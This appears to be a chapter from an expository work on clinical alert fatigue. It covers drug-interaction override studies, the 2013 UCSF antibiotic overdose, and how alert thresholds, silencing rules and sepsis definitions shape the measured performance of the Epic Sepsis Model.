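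In most designs, the order goes through once the doctor dismisses the warning. A warning that is easy to dismiss is called a soft stop, while a hard stop holds up the order until the doctor deals with it. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomized trials of software that advises clinicians. Of the 96 trials that tested alerts, 80 used alerts that interrupted the user, but only 19 of those 80 included a hard stop.

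Drug-safety warnings are frequent, and many are clinically irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders over 11 months, about one for every ten orders. Reviewers examined 382 of the alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had deliberately sampled drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. An irrelevant warning can still be technically correct, like the Philadelphia alarms in the previous section. For example, two drugs may interact, but the dose may be too low to matter, or the doctor may already be checking for the effect.

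### How often prescribers override warnings

The newest meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), reviewed 44 studies and estimated that 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings are overridden (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is only a rough guide to the rate in a particular hospital.

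Most of these studies rely on computer logs, but researchers who observed prescribers in person saw something similar. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 observed alerts.

Doctors often tell researchers that they dismiss warnings for being irrelevant or badly timed. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of general practitioners, who valued alerts as a safeguard but complained that there were too many and that some were inaccurate. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert that appears when they open a patient's chart, because they have opened it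 to do something else. Such an alert might get a better response ten minutes later.

### Whether the overrides were right

A doctor who overrides 80% of warnings may be ignoring them or judging them well. To find out, some researchers have asked pharmacists and physicians to read the patients' charts and decide whether each override was appropriate. The best-known of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covers outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The first two columns of figures below show their results as reported in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The last column multiplies the first two and assumes that the overrides they reviewed were typical.

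| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings at almost exactly the same rate, although nearly all of the allergy overrides were reasonable and almost none of the kidney overrides were. A hospital that tracked only override rates would see no difference between the two types of warning and might cut both.

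These doctors accepted most of the warnings about duplicate drugs, so they weren't dismissing every warning by reflex. But their choices didn't match the experts' view of which warnings mattered.

The experts also disagree with each other. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied interaction warnings in primary care over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues, and found the same override rate of 60%. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study, even though the 496 overrides they reviewed came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. The overrides they judged inappropriate exposed patients to dangerously low blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

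Intensive-care studies show the same pattern. In one study, Wong and colleagues found that doctors overrode 92% of interaction warnings and that 82% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study from the same year, Rehr and colleagues found an override rate of about 87% and judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate. For dose warnings, two studies by Wong and colleagues with overlapping dates judged 44% and 89% of overrides appropriate.

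Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, with kappa scores (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.79 to 0.97, but each study uses its own criteria. One team may accept "will monitor" as a good reason, while another may look for evidence that the monitoring took place. Differences in the warnings themselves probably matter too, since some hospitals had already removed the least useful ones.

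There is some evidence that inappropriate overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review measured harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. But only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

Even an agreed standard would leave a problem. Suppose two prescribers each get 100 warnings, ten of which are important. One reads them carefully, and the other accepts one in five at random.

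| | Careful prescriber | Random prescriber |
|---|---|---|
| Important warnings accepted | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Unimportant warnings accepted | 11 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 99% | 90% |

The two prescribers have identical override rates. The random prescriber also gets 90% of overrides "right", because most warnings are unimportant, so almost any way of dismissing them will look good. Only the first row clearly separates the two prescribers, so a useful test has to compare responses to true and false alerts.

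### Evidence of judgment and of habit

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers such as ibuprofen, which appeared only for patients with a genetic variant that makes their bodies break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's figures imply that they accepted about 96% of the remaining 949.

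Doctors seem to have reasoned that a patient who had been fine on the drug would probably be fine again, so this huge difference doesn't look like fatigue. They were also somewhat more likely to accept alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (70%, compared with 61% for the intermediate group). Their reasoning may not have been medically sound, because a patient can tolerate a short course of a painkiller and still be at risk from a longer one.

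In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used health records to compare two explanations of alert fatigue, overload and gradual desensitization. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. But clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over the following months, although desensitization would predict a decline.

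Habit may explain some of the effect of repeats, but a doctor who had a good reason to reject a reminder last month will often have the same reason this month. Either way, reducing repeats for the same patient seems worthwhile, provided that the software shows the warning again when something relevant changes, such as the patient's kidney function.

Software can also log how long each warning stays open. A doctor may recognize a familiar warning and correctly dismiss it within a second, so a short time does not prove that the warning went unread. The time is more informative when the warning is new to the doctor or its details matter, as with an unusual dose.

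The most worrying evidence is that prescribers overrode alerts that had a strong clinical basis and warned of serious reactions up to 74% of the time, according to Pharmaceutical Press. Prescribers can't have overridden all of these alerts because they were irrelevant.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

One case shows how even a clearly relevant warning can be missed. In 2013, a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times the correct dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a physician who ran the university's hospital medicine division, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around their accounts.

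*Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, by Salber, describes a boy who took one pill twice a day at home and had come in for a colonoscopy. A pharmacist noticed a problem with the original order and asked the doctor to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. The doctor typed 160, thinking this was the total, but the software kept the unit from the earlier order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, evidently about 38.5 kilograms, and calculated a dose of roughly 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ pills.

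A doctor dismissed a drug-safety warning. She had little reason to suspect the order because she had just typed the number the pharmacist had asked for, and the warning looked much like all the others. According to Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, the system didn't distinguish a serious error from a trivial one.

The order then went to the pharmacist, who also got a warning and dismissed it. The pharmacist was expecting an order for 160 and saw one. In an interview on Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter described four pharmacists in a cramped room, with warnings on almost every medication. His interviewer recalled from the book that the pharmacist also trusted this doctor and thought there might be a new research protocol.

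A $7 million robot packed the pills. Wachter said that in the past a technician would have poured them from a jar, and would probably have stopped about halfway to ask what was going on. UCSF (2011) had announced that the robot prepared its first 350,000 doses without error, and it again packed exactly what the order specified.

A nurse filling in on an unfamiliar ward was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She thought the dose was strange. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research program. The boy wasn't alarmed, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. The nurse knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she believed the barcode scanner would show whether the dose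 was correct. When she scanned the first pill, the screen showed that she needed 38 more.

The boy swallowed them all. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

In this case, the doctor and the pharmacist gave the software too little weight by clicking past correct warnings, while the nurse gave it too much. She had noticed the error herself, without any warning, but trusted the scanner over her own judgment when it accepted the pill. She would almost certainly have stopped if the scanner had rejected it, so this step was de facto delegation.

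The hospital appeared to have at least five safeguards, but only three of them, all people, could have caught an error in the order itself. The scanner only compares the pill in the nurse's hand with the order, and the robot also takes the order as given. If three people each independently miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand times. But the three checks aren't independent if each person assumes that the others have already checked, and machines that copy the order forward can make people more confident in it without making it more likely to be right.

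Official statistics may not count harm from missed alerts as a technology problem. In an interview with PSNet, Wachter cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology, which he thought was probably an underestimate. He argued that if a doctor misses an alert after seeing 57 others that day, the technology has contributed to the harm.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

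The warning about 38½ pills should have looked different from the rest. Severity tiers are meant to make such warnings stand out by blocking the most dangerous orders, interrupting the doctor for moderate risks, and showing minor ones without interrupting or not at all.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction rules. One sorted its warnings into tiers by severity, and the other showed them all alike. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers, compared with 34% at the other. The software at the hospital with tiers didn't let doctors override these warnings, so the 100% isn't evidence of better attention. Moderate warnings are a better test because doctors could override them at both hospitals, and they accepted 29% with tiers and 10%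 without. The study wasn't randomized and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people read warnings more carefully when fewer of them are trivial.

More recent figures, from *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, show how much the response depends on the tier.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
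|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and had almost no effect, so the hospital could probably have dropped most of them with little loss. However, the alert levels covered different kinds of error, so the figures don't show what would happen if a particular warning moved to another level.

A hard stop reverses the default, so the patient doesn't get the drug unless someone takes further action. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, tested a nearly hard stop in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with Septra, an antibiotic that can raise warfarin to dangerous levels. The researchers got the response they wanted to 57% of the nearly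 hard stops, compared with 14% of the ordinary warnings.

By the usual measure this was a great success, but the researchers stopped the trial early after four patients' treatment was delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. A false hard stop can keep a patient from a drug they need, whereas a false soft stop delays a doctor by a few seconds. A hard stop therefore makes sense only where the PPV is very high or where almost no patient could need the order as written. A 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic would qualify, but many interactions wouldn't, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to combine the drugs.

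### Sending warnings to pharmacists

Hospitals can also reduce the number of warnings doctors see by sending some to pharmacists, who know more about drugs and can call the doctor when a warning matters. In the San Francisco case, a pharmacist caught the problem with the original order but then missed a far worse one in the correction.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a similar failure. A patient arrived at a rehabilitation facility with an order for ten times her intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The pharmacist got a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, overrode it, and didn't call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. A nurse then recorded giving the drug at that dose, and the patient died.

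Moving the warnings doesn't reduce their number. The hospital with 39,286 alerts in 11 months had about 117 a day. At five minutes each, checking them against the chart would take a pharmacist nearly ten hours a day. A large hospital can afford this, but only if it hires for the work. If it adds the checks to its pharmacists' existing duties, it will probably recreate the conditions in the cramped room in San Francisco.

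### Filters, and who sets them

A filter hides warnings that are unlikely to matter. The simplest filters use facts about the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, for instance, looks for allergy warnings that are probably false because the patient's record shows they have tolerated the drug. Allergy warnings are a good place to start, since Nanji and colleagues found that 92% of overrides of these warnings were appropriate.

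Hospitals can sometimes remove the cause of an error instead of adding a warning. PSNet describes a hospital that, after a mistake, changed its default order for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, from three times a day to once a day. In San Francisco, a safer default that didn't carry over the unit from the previous order would have prevented the overdose without any warning.

Machine-learning filters go further by learning from prescribers' past responses to warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. Feasibility doesn't establish that the filters hide the right warnings, and a filter trained on overrides can repeat prescribers' mistakes. Suppose a hospital had trained one on the responses of prescribers in Nanji's study, who overrode 77% of allergy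 warnings and 78% of kidney warnings. A filter that used only the type of warning would hide both about equally often, although reviewers thought that most of the allergy overrides were right and most of the kidney overrides were wrong. The override rate would still fall, which would look like an improvement.

Training on expert judgments of relevance would avoid this, but they are expensive, and the experts in different studies disagree widely. Someone has to decide whose standard to apply and how many important warnings the hospital is willing to lose.

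That choice moves the decision from the prescriber to whoever sets the filter. A doctor who dismisses a warning has at least had the chance to read it, and remains responsible for the order. When a committee or vendor hides the warning, the order goes through by default and the doctor never learns there was one. This can be reasonable if a named person is responsible for the rule and checks what it hides. Chen and colleagues found that only three of 106 trials reported any ongoing monitoring of the software's performance.

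## The Epic Sepsis Model and the choice of alert threshold

The threshold on a sepsis score determines which patients trigger an alert, much as a committee that filters drug warnings decides which ones a doctor never sees. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its early symptoms are vague, so doctors struggle to tell which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals have a strong reason to look for sepsis before it is obvious.

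### A score every 15 minutes

Hundreds of US hospitals look for sepsis with the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records and had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The model runs inside the health record and scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, based on data such as age, diagnoses, lab results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medications.

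Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. Version 1 is a regression formula that gives each input the same weight at every hospital. Version 2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Version 1's score was supposed to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, as one researcher explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Version 2's score only ranks patients. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

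In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organizations still used version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model and that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### What the threshold decides

Each hospital sets its own alert threshold. For version 2, Epic recommended starting at 25 and choosing a final value after local testing, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A patient whose score stays below the threshold receives ordinary care by default, with no alert to prompt an extra look.

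Dutta and colleagues recorded version 2's scores for 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston, without showing the scores to clinicians. Of these visits, 5,832 involved sepsis by the definition Epic used to train the model. The table uses their results to compare a threshold of 9 with a higher one that would catch 60% of the cases. It counts each visit once, however many alerts the patient would have set off.

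| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | about 42,000 | about 17,500 | about 24,500 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | about 4,800 | about 3,500 | about 1,300 |
| PPV | 11% | 20% | 5% |

Choosing the higher threshold would spare staff about 24,500 flagged visits in less than six months, but it would leave about 1,300 more cases of sepsis to ordinary care. Clinicians may well notice many of those cases without an alert. Still, whoever sets the threshold decides before any patients arrive which of them will get an extra look.

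The choice depends on the last column, which shows that only about one in 19 of the extra flagged visits involves sepsis. Under the earlier rule that answering an alarm is worthwhile when the PPV exceeds *F*/(*F*+*M*), the lower threshold makes sense only if a missed case is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the overall PPV of 11% would give a ratio of only eight, because that average includes the more accurate alerts that both thresholds would raise.

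A single threshold also produces very different results in different groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals with a threshold of 25. The model flagged 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69, but only 35% in patients under 34. Among patients without sepsis, it flagged about a third of the older group and less than 1% of the younger one. The 35% is a rough estimate because the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases. Still, a hospital using this threshold would give far more extra attention to its older patients, whether or not they had sepsis, and would rely mostly on its clinicians to notice sepsis in the younger ones.

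The workload created by a fixed threshold can change as the patients change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the model at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, so no patient's score could trigger one. The researchers didn't check how many of the alerts were true, but even a perfectly accurate model can overwhelm its users if the number of sick patients rises faster than the number of staff.

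### How version 1 performed

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an influential test of version 1 on more than 38,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had promised at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

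At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Clinicians gave 60% of the patients it missed timely antibiotics anyway.

An alert is most useful for a patient whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. By the same figures, roughly 680 other patients with sepsis got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model flagged about 21% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians treated late, compared with about 39% of those they treated on time.

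One possible reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score may have risen partly because the doctor was worried. Researchers at the University of Michigan suspected something of this kind in 2024, after recalculating the AUROC using only scores from before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that it fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An alert that follows the doctor's own suspicion can't influence the decision much, but it still takes time to dismiss.

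Epic disputed the 2021 results. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the test hypothetical because it skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do first. Epic argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team, which wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward should have a higher one. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

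The point about different users is fair, because a team dedicated to answering alerts can handle more of them than a busy ward nurse. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. It also couldn't have improved the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients regardless of the threshold.

Epic had a stronger case when it compared the model with what hospitals used before. Its director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older set of simple rules, and identified about 10% more patients with sepsis. If these figures, which are Epic's own, hold elsewhere, a hospital could gain by replacing SIRS with the model even though most of its alerts would still be false.

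Michigan may also have been an unusually difficult setting for version 1. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When Wong and colleagues later ran it in the background at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A meta-analysis that TechTarget describes put the average at 0.65, although Epic replied that most of the research covered its first-generation models.

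### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of version 2, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model on their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

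| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, counting each encounter once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1's PPV at the same sensitivity was only 7% to 14%.

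A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. Epic's suggested starting value of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. A hospital that adopted it without a local test wouldn't know whether it would catch more or fewer than 60% of its own cases.

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were correct less often there than at OHSU, where the AUROC was lower. This is because sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU.

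The 60% sensitivity also overstates how much sepsis version 2 detects. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, a routine test. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and hadn't had the test, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan falls to about 42%. A faster blood test might help some of them more than any change to the alert threshold.

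Version 2 depends less on clinicians' suspicions than version 1 did. When the researchers used only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the typical case that the model caught, the alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop when they used only scores from before antibiotics or cultures. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, so the model's accuracy may still depend partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

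Clinicians could also make the model look better than it is by acting on its alerts. The four health systems were using version 2's alerts during the test, and their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. A doctor who ordered both because of an alert could therefore help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to version 2 and the sites had already been using version 1's alerts. The Boston studies avoid the problem because clinicians there never saw the scores, and their results were broadly similar when they counted each patient once.

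### Counting patients and counting alerts

Most published figures for sepsis models count each patient once, which makes a model that scores patients every 15 minutes look more accurate than its individual alerts are. Suppose two patients each score above the threshold at 20 hourly checks. The first develops sepsis just after the last check, and the second never does. Counted by patient, the PPV is 50%. But if an alert counts as true only when sepsis begins within eight hours, only the first patient's last eight alerts are true, out of 40 in total, and the PPV is 20%.

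Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospitalizations. To count by patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the stay for patients who never developed sepsis. To count by prediction, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

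| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Repeated alerts explain only part of the gap. Counting by patient also excludes any false alert that came more than eight hours before a patient's sepsis began. Patients without sepsis usually had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

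The fall in AUROC is unusually large. Other studies that counted by prediction reported much higher values, of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems over a 12-hour horizon and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over eight hours. One likely reason is that the Boston-area hospitals studied by Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version of the model without local tuning. The researchers' method may also matter, because they calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. The average therefore did not benefit from the model assigning higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common.

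The low PPV is more consistent across studies. At the four health systems it was 3% to 5% over 12 hours, or 21 to 35 alerts per case. The number of alerts per case drops sharply over longer time horizons. At Michigan, staff would have to evaluate 69 alerts to find one case that began within four hours, 35 for one within 12 hours, and eight for one at any time during the stay. For version 1, Healthcare Innovation reports 109 alerts per case over four hours.

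The right count for a hospital depends on what its staff do after an alert. If a nurse adds the patient to a watch list once and keeps checking, each patient is one piece of work, and the figure of about eight is reasonable. If every alert is a new request to examine the patient, the hospital needs the larger figures. At ten minutes each, reviewing 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis would take almost six hours. A hospital that plans its staffing from the per-patient PPV but sends every alert will have far too few people to review them.

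### What silencing hides

The obvious remedy for repeated alerts is silencing. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silencing window, the number of alerts fell substantially at all four health systems, but the PPV stayed low. They recommend that hospitals use some form of silencing, while noting that it can't make the alerts more accurate.

When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same eight-hour window, the AUROC fell from an already low 0.62, counted by prediction, to 0.53, almost the same as chance. They think the likely cause is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often have a false alert first, which then blocks the alerts that would have been useful.

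For example, a patient comes in with a fever, and her score reaches 27 at 1 pm. A nurse gets the alert, finds nothing alarming and moves on. At 6 pm the patient gets worse and her score climbs to 60, but the software sends no further alerts until 9 pm. Sepsis begins at 9:30. The 1 pm alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours before onset, and the software has blocked any useful alert until the last half hour. The rule that suppresses repeat alerts, rather than the nurse or the doctor, determined that the change at 6 pm would be ignored. This is de facto delegation, even though a person responded to the only alert that appeared before 9 pm.

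Timing makes this worse. At the study hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. Scores were also most likely to cross the threshold in the first two hours, when 13.6% did, compared with less than 3% later. An alert then would silence the software for much of the period when sepsis was most likely to begin.

The two sets of results are compatible, because one measures how many alerts silencing removes and the other measures how well the remaining alerts separate patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. Tuttle and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, and they used the untuned model, which may produce more early false alerts than a tuned one. The drop might therefore be much smaller at a hospital that has tuned its model. A lower AUROC also doesn't prove that patients get worse care. Losing a 6 pm alert does little harm if the nurse responded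 to the 1 pm alert by checking on the patient every hour, but it is dangerous if she dismissed the earlier alert and forgot about it.

A hospital can reduce repeat alerts without a fixed window. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes software that treats a run of high scores as one episode. It alerts once when the episode starts and again only if the risk climbs well above its starting level, with a limit on how often this can happen. The episode ends once the risk has stayed below the threshold for a while. In the example, the jump from 27 to 60 would probably have triggered a second alert at 6 pm. This seems better than an eight-hour window because it suppresses repeats but still alerts staff when the risk rises substantially, though someone has to decide how large a rise warrants another alert.

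Hospitals should also choose the threshold and the silencing rule together. A lower threshold catches more cases, but it starts the silent period earlier and on weaker evidence, so a long silent period could hide some of the alerts the lower threshold was meant to add. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, a study of children in intensive care, replayed past admissions with different thresholds, with new scores every one, two or 12 hours, and with silent periods of 0, 12 or 24 hours. To check for hidden alerts, a hospital with stored sepsis scores could replay its own data this way and count the cases whose only timely alert the rule would have suppressed.

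### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

All of these figures depend on who counts as having sepsis. There is no single test for it, so researchers apply a set of rules to the health record. Dutta and colleagues compared the model's scores against three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research, and Epic trained version 2 on it. US hospitals must file quality reports based on SEP-1. The Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public-health surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ damage.

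| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

With the same patients and model, changing the definition of sepsis could cut the PPV almost in half or more than triple the warning time. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because it counted fewer than half as many cases. The same evaluation could support both a vendor's claim of a 0.94 AUROC and a critic's claim that 93% of the alerts were false.

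Much of the 2021 argument over version 1 was about definitions too. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, objected that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized, at the time they recognized it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined and timed sepsis differently. A separate study that used diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan study, but it also covered different patients.

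A hospital should therefore choose a definition of sepsis that matches the patients it wants staff to see before it sets a threshold. None of the three definitions would justify acting on the score alone. In the Mass General Brigham data, the PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that very few patients reached, so treating every flagged patient for sepsis would be wrong at least half the time.

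The definitions also miss cases of sepsis that clinicians miss. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to health records, counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis nobody recognizes or treats, researchers will count the alert as a false alarm.

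## Sepsis alerts that staff are assigned to review

Even an accurate sepsis alert helps only if it leads someone to look at the patient. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Hospitals that assign sepsis alerts to specific staff have reported response rates of 70% to 95%. But a response doesn't necessarily change a patient's care, and the evidence that assigning alerts saves lives is weaker than the response rates suggest.

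### A nurse who watches the list

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier alert system at the hospital had caused a lot of alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. The designers therefore sent the alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses instead of emergency staff. These nurses already went wherever a patient was getting worse.

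The nurse monitors every emergency patient remotely, on a tablet or phone. A model updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour, and a separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Patients who meet the criteria appear on black cards, and those at high risk appear on red ones. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the chart and phones the senior emergency physician. Patients go on the treatment list only if the physician agrees that they need treatment. The nurse then writes a note in the health record and checks that emergency staff complete the recommended steps over the next six hours. If the nurse can't reach the physician, the patient gets ordinary emergency care.

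The app's first version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours. The designers later removed that option, so every patient now stays visible on one of four lists.

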